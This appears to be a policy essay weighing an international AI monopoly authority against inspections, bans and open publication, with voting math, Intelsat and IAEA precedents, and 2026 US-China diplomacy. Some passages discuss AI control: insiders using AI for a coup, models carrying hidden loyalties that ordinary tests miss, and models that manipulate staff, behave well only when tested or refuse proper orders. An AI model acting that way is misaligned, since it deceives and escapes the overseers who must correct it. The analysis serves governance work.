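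The laboratory could also claim that a secret project was catching up. With no lawful competitors, this would be its best argument for going faster, and its own experts would be among the few people able to judge the claim. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a similar problem in a project run by the US government alone. It proposes separating the people who track rival countries' progress from the people who build the AI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify moving faster. Several scientists from the wartime bomb project later came to believe that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious.

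Separating the laboratory from the regulator, as Congress did in 1974, would not be enough by itself. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly supervised private power companies, while the government's own weapons plants continued to regulate themselves. Congress did not give the plants an outside safety board until 1988. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, that board can demand access and a response to its recommendations, but the Department of Energy doesn't have to accept them. An AI authority's laboratory would resemble the weapons plants more than the power stations, because the same governments would own the laboratory and appoint its regulator. The regulator would therefore need the legal power to stop a training run, a power the weapons board never had over work at the plants.

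It would also have to stay in touch with the laboratory. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between estimating risks and deciding what to do about them, but it didn't recommend completely separate staffs, partly because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staffs anyway because so much is at stake, and suggests they meet weekly.

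### If there is no rival

The AEC had outside critics who understood nuclear technology, but an AI authority might have very few. If its monopoly worked, only its current and former staff would have recent experience with frontier AI, so an error in its methods could go unnoticed for a long time.

Rivals also make power harder to abuse. If one of five AI companies used its models to try to take over a government, the government could ask the other four for help. If an authority with the only advanced AI tried this, the government would have only much weaker systems to defend itself with.

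Countries can also usually leave an international organisation that treats them badly. Intelsat's first treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), let members withdraw with three months' notice. A country that left a true AI monopoly would still have no right to build advanced AI, so its threat to leave would be much weaker.

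Defenders of an authority reply that competition can concentrate power too. If AI speeds up AI research, a company or country that is a few months ahead might gain a permanent lead. The winner would then have as much power as the authority, but without a charter or any foreign votes to restrain it. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is also safer than one leader picked at random.

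The argument about the median leader works only if that leader has the deciding vote. With 52% of the votes, the US government could settle most questions alone, so the other members would have to rely on the checks they had negotiated.

The reply is strongest if one developer is bound to pull far ahead, because then the choice is between an authority and some other monopoly. If several developers are likely to stay close together, they can check one another, and an authority would remove that protection. MacAskill has become more hesitant about Forethought's project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild.

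An AI authority could limit the problem by keeping its monopoly small, as the 1946 consultants wanted to do with theirs. If it reserved only the most dangerous training for itself, plenty of skilled people would still work elsewhere, and they would make good critics. But if the authority had far better AI than they did, they might not be able to stop it from doing something they had criticised.

### Counting the votes

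Suppose the United States has 35% of the votes on the authority's board, China 25%, the European Union 15%, and all other countries 25%. For simplicity, assume the other countries vote together.

| Votes needed | Smallest groups that can decide | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | US and China; US and the other countries; China, EU and the other countries | Nobody |
| 70% | US and any two of the rest | US |
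| 80% | US, China and the other countries | US, China, and the other countries if they stay united |

A member has a veto if everyone else's votes together don't reach the threshold. Without the United States, the other members have 65% of the votes, which is enough at a threshold of 60% but not at 70%. Without China, the other members have 75%, so China gets a veto only at 80%.

If decisions required 60% of the vote, the United States and China could run the authority between them, although they have only about a fifth of the world's people. If decisions required 80%, they would also need the other countries, but the EU's votes would make no difference. The United States, China and the other countries have 85% without the EU, and if any of them refused, the EU's votes couldn't make up the shortfall. In practice the other countries would sometimes split, and the EU's votes would then count.

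Higher voting thresholds protect more members but make deadlock more likely. Deadlock is more dangerous if the board needs 80% of the votes to stop a training run than if it needs 80% to start one, because a deadlocked board would let the run continue rather than keep it from starting.

It should be hard to start a run and easy to stop one. The IOCCR's minority right to force a pause is one such rule. The authority's compute limit could also fall on a fixed schedule unless the board voted to keep it unchanged. But a government could force a pause to win a trade concession, and a long pause would give a secret project time to catch up.

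Intelsat shows how governments have handled these problems. Under the 1964 agreement in the UK Treaty Series, the United States had 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, required 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% in all.

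The figure of 12.5 was chosen so that the United States would need the support of at least one European country, since Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%. To break deadlocks, the treaty lowered the margin to 8.5 points after 60 days for some decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them if the other three countries sided with the United States.

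The treaty also dealt with a conflict of interest. COMSAT, the American company that cast the US votes, also managed the satellite system for everyone. Its pay as manager was one of the 14 subjects that needed foreign support. An AI authority that hired an American company to build its models would need a similar rule.

These terms were temporary, and the United States had less control under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it had invested. An important decision passed if at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes agreed to it, or if all but three members did, whatever their share of the votes. The largest member could usually block such a decision, but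 it needed at least three others on its side.

The second route is the most useful part for an AI authority. With the example's 70% threshold, it would let the United States block a proposal that divided the members but not one that nearly all of them supported.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that most decisions under Intelsat's first agreement were unanimous. This is encouraging, but members had less to fear from a bad decision about satellites than they would from one about superintelligence. Intelsat also could not use its satellites to overpower a member that voted against it.

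Forethought's AI treaty is closer to the 1964 rules than to the later ones. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%, enough to veto them. The nine founders would together hold 67%, so they could pass major decisions without the support of any country that joined later. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty leaves out this requirement, which would be worth restoring. Companies could buy shares that carry no votes. If they bought all 23% of the shares open to later members, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and might then be able to take major decisions alone, depending on how the authority counted non-voting shares.

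### Money and terms of office

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the 1946 Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, by controlling their budgets and investigating them. Control of the budget is a strong check because members can use it without proving that anyone broke a rule.

Control over the budget works badly with vetoes. Any permanent member of the Security Council could cut off the authority's funding if it needed a new budget every year, or block cuts if last year's budget continued automatically. Some spending should never be in doubt, because a site full of dangerous models with unpaid guards would itself be a threat. The founders could guarantee several years of funding for security and the regulator, and put only the development budget to a yearly vote. Members could then slow the laboratory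 down without weakening security or the regulator.

Fixed terms would protect the head of the regulator from being fired over an unwelcome decision. A single long term would be better than a renewable one, because someone who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it. Oppenheimer lost his place as an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 when the government didn't renew his term.

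Hastings-Woodhouse points to the board that oversees American nuclear weapons plants, which has up to five members and allows no more than three from the same party. An AI authority could similarly limit the number of seats held by one country and its close allies.

### Checks inside the laboratory

Voting rules matter only if the staff do what the board decides and tell it what it needs to know. The most detailed plan for this comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts in AI safety and governance. Her plan is for an American project, so some of it would need changing, but an international laboratory would face many of the same problems.

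Her project would have a board of civilian technical experts with binding powers over safety. The builders would need approval from a supermajority of the board at several points in a model's development: before the main training run, after it, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Each time, the burden of proof would be on the builders, who would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough.

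Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by asking one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Senior staff would have to approve any halt longer than about an hour, which would limit how long a spy could abuse the rule. The board would have the final say. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

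Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel of experts from outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and they could appeal. This process would matter even more at an authority with a monopoly, because a researcher who resigned in protest could not join a more careful competitor.

An audit team would check whether everyone followed the rules and whether the rules worked. The auditors should report to the member states rather than to the authority's director, who could otherwise suppress their findings. They should also publish what they can. The US Defense Department, for example, has to send its inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year, and they become public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security.

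The safety cases are the least certain part of the plan. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. An American project might be tempted to relax the rules for fear of China. A global authority with a secure monopoly could wait because it would have no rival to fear, so a monopoly might improve its staff's motives in some ways even if it corrupted them in others.

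### Insiders and their AI

All these checks assume the people in charge will obey the rules. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for an "internal coup", in which a group inside the project uses its AI to take power. The response might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. An international authority has no army, so the soldiers would probably come from the host country. Inviting them in would give that country an opportunity to seize the project.

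AI could make such a coup easier. People who seize power normally need help from soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems did most of the authority's work and obeyed whoever ran it, a few people might be enough.

Splitting the keys to the weights would require more people to take part in unlocking them. Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose any two of three governments should be able to unlock a model with the secret number 7. The authority draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step. It tells the first government that the line's height is 10 after one step, the second that it is 13 after two, and the third that it is 16 after three. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One government alone has only one point, and a line through that point could start at any height. Real systems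 use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret.

To require six of the nine founders to unlock a model, the authority would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to draw. The United States would hold one share of the key, like every other founder, whatever its percentage of the votes. But if one official generates the key, that official could keep a copy. Insiders might also wait until the members had unlocked a model, and then misuse it.

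The members could still switch off the chips. Because the United States might not let every founder shut down everything, Forethought proposes a milder version in which each founder owns part of the computing power and can destroy only that part. A small country could then weaken the authority in protest, but many countries would have to act to stop it.

Published rules for how the models behave could help as well. In Forethought's treaty, a two-thirds vote would set limits on these rules, for example that no model may be loyal to any one country or person. Outsiders could then test the released models against the rules, but not the models the authority keeps for itself, which are the ones insiders would use. Auditors would need to see how the staff had trained those models, because somebody could add a hidden loyalty that ordinary tests would miss.

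A model that refuses improper orders has to judge which orders are improper. If its aims differ from the authority's, it may refuse proper ones, or behave well only when it detects a test. People would have to keep checking its work, which gets harder as AI does more of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of AI that makes research 30 times faster, which could require 30 times as many hours of human review. She would set a hard limit on how much the project could speed up, so that reviewers could keep pace.

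## Would states and companies hand over control?

The United States and China show no sign of wanting to hand over control of advanced AI, and the leading companies have offered only to slow down. They might reconsider if they came to see the race as much more dangerous, or if a deal gave the leading country more than an equal share. But each would also have to trust the others to keep the deal, and few do now.

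### What each party would give up

The United States would give up its lead in AI by joining an authority. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, joining would make the country less secure as well as cost it a lot of money. The authority would have to promise a better defence, but it couldn't prove that it had one until after the handover.

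China would give up its chance to catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can. But much of China's computing power depends on chips that other countries can cut off. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips.

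The US Commerce Department acted against the rented data centres on 16 November with a new rule. The rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

An authority could therefore offer China a supply of advanced computing that Washington couldn't cut off by itself. But if the authority controlled the world's chip factories, China would have to hand over its own chip industry, which it is building to avoid depending on foreigners. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators expect Washington to tighten its controls further, and think this will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. They might see an authority in which the United States had the most votes as another export control.

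Most other states have no frontier AI to surrender, but they would give up the hope of building their own. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it. Their governments might gladly join an authority that guaranteed them access to good models, but they have reason to doubt they would get much say in how it was run. Chesterman cites a UN review of prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that seven rich countries took part in all of them and more than a hundred countries took part in none.

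These states would lose some bargaining power too. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. A country that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers can play one off against the other, but a monopoly would leave only one supplier of the most advanced AI.

### Buying out the companies

In 1946 the US government owned Oak Ridge and Hanford, so it could offer them to an international agency without buying them first. Today companies own nearly everything an AI authority would want. Chesterman notes that by 2022 companies were responsible for all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked.

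Buying out the companies would be extremely expensive. A funding round that Anthropic announced in February 2026 valued it at $380 billion, and it would probably cost more now. Buying the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about another $620 billion at the earlier price of $31,000 each. If the authority bought only as many chips as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using, it would need fewer than 4 million, which would cost less than $124 billion.

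It isn't obvious what a fair price for these companies would be. Their investors are mostly paying for future profits, and expect many of those profits to come from models more powerful than today's. An authority that paid the full market price would be compensating investors for profits from the systems it existed to keep off the market. If it paid less, the investors would probably sue. The market price would also fall as soon as a takeover looked likely, and the owners would complain that governments had driven it down before buying.

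The law might treat a takeover and a ban differently. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually base this on market value. A government that only forbids a harmful activity may owe nothing. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. Later courts have been more willing to order payment when a rule goes too far, so AI companies could still have a claim. But MAGIC's moratorium, which leaves companies their chips and smaller models, should cost governments much less than the IOCCR's plan to take over the big data centres.

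Congress faced a small version of this problem when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the government ownership of all the country's bomb material, cancelled patents that were useful only for making it or for atomic weapons, and provided for just compensation. Compensation was manageable because there was hardly any private atomic industry.

Instead of paying cash, the authority could also give companies shares in its profits or hire them to do its work, as under Forethought's plan. A company that won a contract might do very well, but companies that didn't would still want money. Most of that money would go to American shareholders, so it would be hard to persuade Brazil or Indonesia to contribute. The United States could pay the companies itself, but it would probably ask for more votes in return.

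Some heads of AI companies have said they want to go more slowly. Common Dreams reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Other company heads have been less supportive.

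These statements are good evidence that the companies feel trapped in a race, but weak evidence that they would accept a monopoly. If every company slowed down together, each would keep its models, customers and place in the race, whereas an authority would take away their frontier business. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, argues that AI companies often blame China for the race when the fiercest pressure comes from one another. If so, the American government could relieve much of that pressure with national rules, and the companies would have even less reason to want an authority.

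### A bargain between two countries

Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner gets a prize worth 1. The leader has a 70% chance of winning. The race also has a 20% risk of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they race, the leader can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize, and its rival can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Now suppose an authority would cut the risk of disaster to 5% and split the prize equally. Each country could expect 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Their combined expected payoff would rise from 0.80 to 0.95, but the leader would be worse off than in the race, so it would refuse.

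The leader would instead prefer half the prize if it put the risk of disaster from racing above about 32%. At a 40% risk, for example, it could expect only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 from racing.

A bigger share would also persuade it, even at the original risk. With 60% of the prize, it could expect 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, slightly better than racing.

| Leader's share under the authority | Leader expects | Rival expects | Who does better than in a race with a 20% risk |
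|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.475 | Rival only |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.38 | Both |
| 70% | 0.665 | 0.285 | Both |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.19 | Leader only |

Any share between about 59% and 75% for the leader makes both countries better off, so there is plenty of room for a deal if they agree about the odds. But if the rival believes that its own chance of winning is 50%, it will demand at least 42% of the prize. The leader still wants at least 59%, so the two demands add up to at least 101% and no split can satisfy both. This is roughly McGuire's worry about the United States and China. The United States is ahead, but China thinks it can catch up.

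The example treats disaster as no worse than losing the race. A leader who thought disaster was much worse, because everyone might die, would be easier to persuade. If disaster counts as −1 instead of 0, racing is worth 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36 to the leader, and half the prize under the authority is worth 0.475 − 0.05 = 0.425. The leader would then accept an equal split without changing its estimate of the risk.

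But the example assumes that countries can divide the prize. They can divide profits and medicines, but military dominance is only worth having if the other side doesn't have it. The example also assumes that each country has a single set of interests, when American companies might gain from racing even if the United States as a whole did not.

The most important omission is trust. A 60% share gives the leader only 0.01 more than racing. If it thinks there is even a 2% chance that its rival will cheat and leave it with nothing, the deal is worth 0.57 × 0.98 = 0.559, which is less than racing, so it should refuse. If the leader's share were 70%, each country would still gain even if it thought the chance of being cheated was as high as 15%. This suggests that each side's share should roughly match its chance of winning the race, though a Chinese leader would find it hard to sign a treaty that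 gave the United States more than twice as much as China.

Trust matters more as time passes, because the leader gives up its advantage at the start but receives its share of the profits over many years. Once its lead is gone, the other members might vote to reduce that share, and the former leader could no longer threaten to resume the race with an advantage. A similar fear about who would go first contributed to the failure of the 1946 talks.

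### Where governments stand

The most important talks are between Washington and Beijing, and so far the two governments have mostly discussed how to warn each other of accidents. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese announcement calls the technology AI.

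The channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The two governments scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Bessent has said that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups.

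Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but left their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This rule would be useful, but no written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

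On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a clear rejection of an authority. China sounds more willing. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a foreign ministry spokesman has called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. But a central role could mean hosting meetings, which is far less than running China's laboratories.

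American and Chinese experts have made more detailed proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published theirs shortly before the September summit, after taking part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. According to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also wants a military hotline, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the phrase for different rules.

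These proposals cover how each country uses its own AI and would leave both free to build more. That may be why the dialogue has lasted. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has kept it going since 2019. A hotline can work on that basis because a country that ignores it is no worse off. An authority needs much more trust because its members would give up what they would need to protect themselves if it failed.

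AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, lists the main events. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

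There is no sign in any of this that a government has proposed a monopoly body.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

Some legislators want to go further than their governments, but they favour a ban. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September that would prohibit superintelligence at home and require the government to promote an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Developers who broke the ban could go to prison for 20 years, and their companies could be forced to close.

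Other American bills would leave development with the companies. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in July, would require the largest developers to accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have worked on a stronger bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Congress is unlikely to consider any of these before January 2027. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, but he can still veto any bill Congress passes.

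A national ban could make an authority easier to create. Companies that could no longer lawfully build superintelligence would have less to sell, so buying them out would cost less. Governments would also no longer be giving up something their own companies were about to finish. MAGIC's designers imagined a similar path from national moratoriums to a treaty.

However, one of them, Miotti, has changed his proposal. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wants a coalition of strong countries to enforce a ban, and adds that this "does not mean a global regulator". As recently as 2024, his organisation, ControlAI, suggested returning to the more ambitious idea of an international organisation that would promote safe AI and prevent the spread of dangerous systems (*Cold War to Code War*). Miotti may have changed his mind about what would work, or only about what politicians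 will listen to. Either way, it is a bad sign for an authority that one of its best-known advocates now reassures readers that he isn't proposing a global regulator.

### Would a crisis change their minds?

Sceptics can also cite Chesterman, who argues that there is a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. The governments and companies with the most power over the technology gain the most from developing it, while those with the most reason to want controls have little power to impose them. He adds that governments outside the European Union have hesitated even to pass national laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad.

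He also recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and difficult. AI fits this pattern well. Google reportedly bought DeepMind for about £400 million in 2014, when few politicians had heard of it. A government would now need hundreds of billions of dollars to buy a leading AI company.

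Relations between the United States and China make this harder still, and the two governments are unlikely to share a laboratory soon. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes how each has begun to treat the other's technology as a threat. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese robots, and Alibaba has stopped its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor.

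Supporters of strict control reply that what is politically possible can change quickly after a shock, as it did after Hiroshima. Miotti makes a similar argument about September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a post that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 153 million views in 36 hours. Within three days, more than 70 British parliamentarians had called on the prime minister to adopt the bill to ban superintelligence.

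I think the reply is right that governments could come to accept far more than they do now, but the events of 2026 are only limited evidence that they would accept an authority. After the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's warning, politicians moved towards incident reporting, slower development and bans, none of which requires a country to put its best AI under foreign control. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, though, and a real disaster might have a much larger effect.

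A disaster would also have a culprit, which could make agreement harder. If an American AI agent shut down hospitals in China, Beijing might decide that the race was too dangerous for anyone to continue, or that it needed stronger AI of its own for protection. In the bargaining example, the first reaction raises the estimated risk of racing and the second raises the estimated chance of being cheated. Suppose the disaster raises the leader's estimate of the risk from 20% to 40%. With a 60% share of the prize, the leader would then join even if it thought there was a 25% chance of being cheated, whereas before the disaster a 2% chance was enough to deter it. A crisis could therefore make an authority much more acceptable, as long as the two countries did not respond by blaming each other.

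## Would a weaker arrangement do as well?

On most views of the risk, a weaker arrangement would do as well as a monopoly or better. A monopoly is the better choice mainly if advanced AI is too dangerous for several competing developers to build but safe enough for one careful developer. If it is less dangerous than that, inspections would be enough, and if it is more dangerous, nobody should build it. The alternatives might also be easier to agree on, because none of them requires the United States or China to hand its best AI to somebody else.

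### Inspectors on the model of the IAEA

The IAEA's main job comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear powers, and its other members promise not to build bombs and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Inspectors audit accounts, seal containers and watch plants by camera. Scher and colleagues cite figures of more than 700 declared facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

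The IAEA has to leave enforcement to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. In 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect suspicious sites in North Korea, partly because of intelligence from its members. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the NPT, and the Council asked it to reconsider. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and two governments did the enforcing instead of the Council. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the declaration, and the United States joined in nine days later.

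Still, 191 countries have joined the NPT, and people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear powers low. Besides the five that the treaty recognises, only North Korea and three countries that never joined (India, Pakistan and Israel) have nuclear weapons today.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would give AI inspectors more leverage. Each country would first regulate its own developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before a frontier training run and auditing large data centres. An International AI Agency would then check whether the national rules were good enough. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that this should be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because each item they cover has between 6 and 59 manufacturers,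 while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

The best argument for this weaker arrangement over a monopoly is that it creates no new concentration of power. Nobody could seize the agency's models, because it would have none. The agency could also start small, with a registry of chips and a few trial audits, and grow out of the network of national institutes that already test AI. The record of Britain's AISI suggests that the agency's staff could understand frontier models without building them.

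A defender of the monopoly would reply, as the 1946 consultants did, that inspectors who allow dangerous work will learn too late that somebody has misused it. The IAEA can take a month to notice a theft and still act in time, but AI inspectors might have only hours.

The inspectors would also have to concentrate on the United States and China, whereas the IAEA does most of its work in countries that have given up nuclear weapons. Withholding chips would work badly against either country. Besides inspectors, Belfield proposes a US-led project with allies and companies, which would do the frontier training and eventually absorb the remaining projects. That would make his proposal similar to Forethought's international project.

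### A ban on building it at all

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would forbid everyone, including its own enforcement body, to build superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It would thus adopt the "red light" rule of 1946 without creating the Authority.

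| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing, and only with methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
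| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners could keep their chips, but governments would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s within 120 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get no new chips. The United States and China, which would run the treaty's Executive Council, could cap global chip production.

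In their summary, Scher and colleagues mention only "other means" of stopping a violator after sanctions. Under the treaty text itself, a member could launch a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre as a last resort, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. In an emergency, a member could take these steps without trying sanctions first.

The Council acts by consensus, a weakness Baruch would have recognised, so the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a ruling that one of its bombings was unjustified. Each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites for verification, which the draft deliberately allows.

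The case for a ban over a monopoly is that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and moving the work to an international laboratory wouldn't change that. If a careful authority had only a 2% chance each year of losing control of its AI, its chance of losing control at least once over twenty years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Scher and colleagues think the world may need to wait decades, and a ban would avoid this risk for the whole period.

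A ban may also be easier to explain to the public than an authority. Scher and colleagues note that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely.

The monopolist can answer that the risk needn't stay at 2%, because a laboratory that works with advanced AI might learn how to make it safer. A ban would slow that learning because it also covers much of the research. It would also leave the chips in place, so if the treaty collapsed, a country could start a forbidden training run almost immediately, with no authority ahead of it in AI. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and factories might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they accept the danger because they would rather keep the benefits of existing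 AI.

I find the ban more convincing as a first step. Both plans need nearly the same system for tracking chips, and governments could add a laboratory to a ban later. Closing a laboratory that already had thousands of staff and dangerous models would be much harder. Scher and colleagues leave room for adding one later, because one of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

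### Plan A: spread the technology on purpose

An authority would try to keep dangerous knowledge inside one organisation. Plan A, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would instead require companies to make such knowledge public. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, sets out the main steps. Countries declare their chips, and the whole world stops training new models while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which means frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Data centres that only serve customers could stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders,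 and an international consortium decides which of the published methods are too dangerous to use.

Plan A's best argument against a monopoly is that it could give a few people too much power. AI Futures Project fears that even if superintelligent AI obeyed its makers, a tiny group, possibly one person, would control all of it for some months and could take over the world. That fear is about AI companies, but the director of an authority could be in the same position. If dozens of companies had similar AI, and outsiders could read how each had trained it, it would be much harder to prepare a takeover in secret. Outside researchers could also find safety problems that a closed laboratory had missed.

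An advocate of the monopoly would first reply that nobody can take back a published algorithm. Plan A might keep superintelligence out of reach for years while making weaker but still dangerous AI cheaper to train. A small group that wanted help with a biological weapon could use the world's best methods and ignore the consortium.

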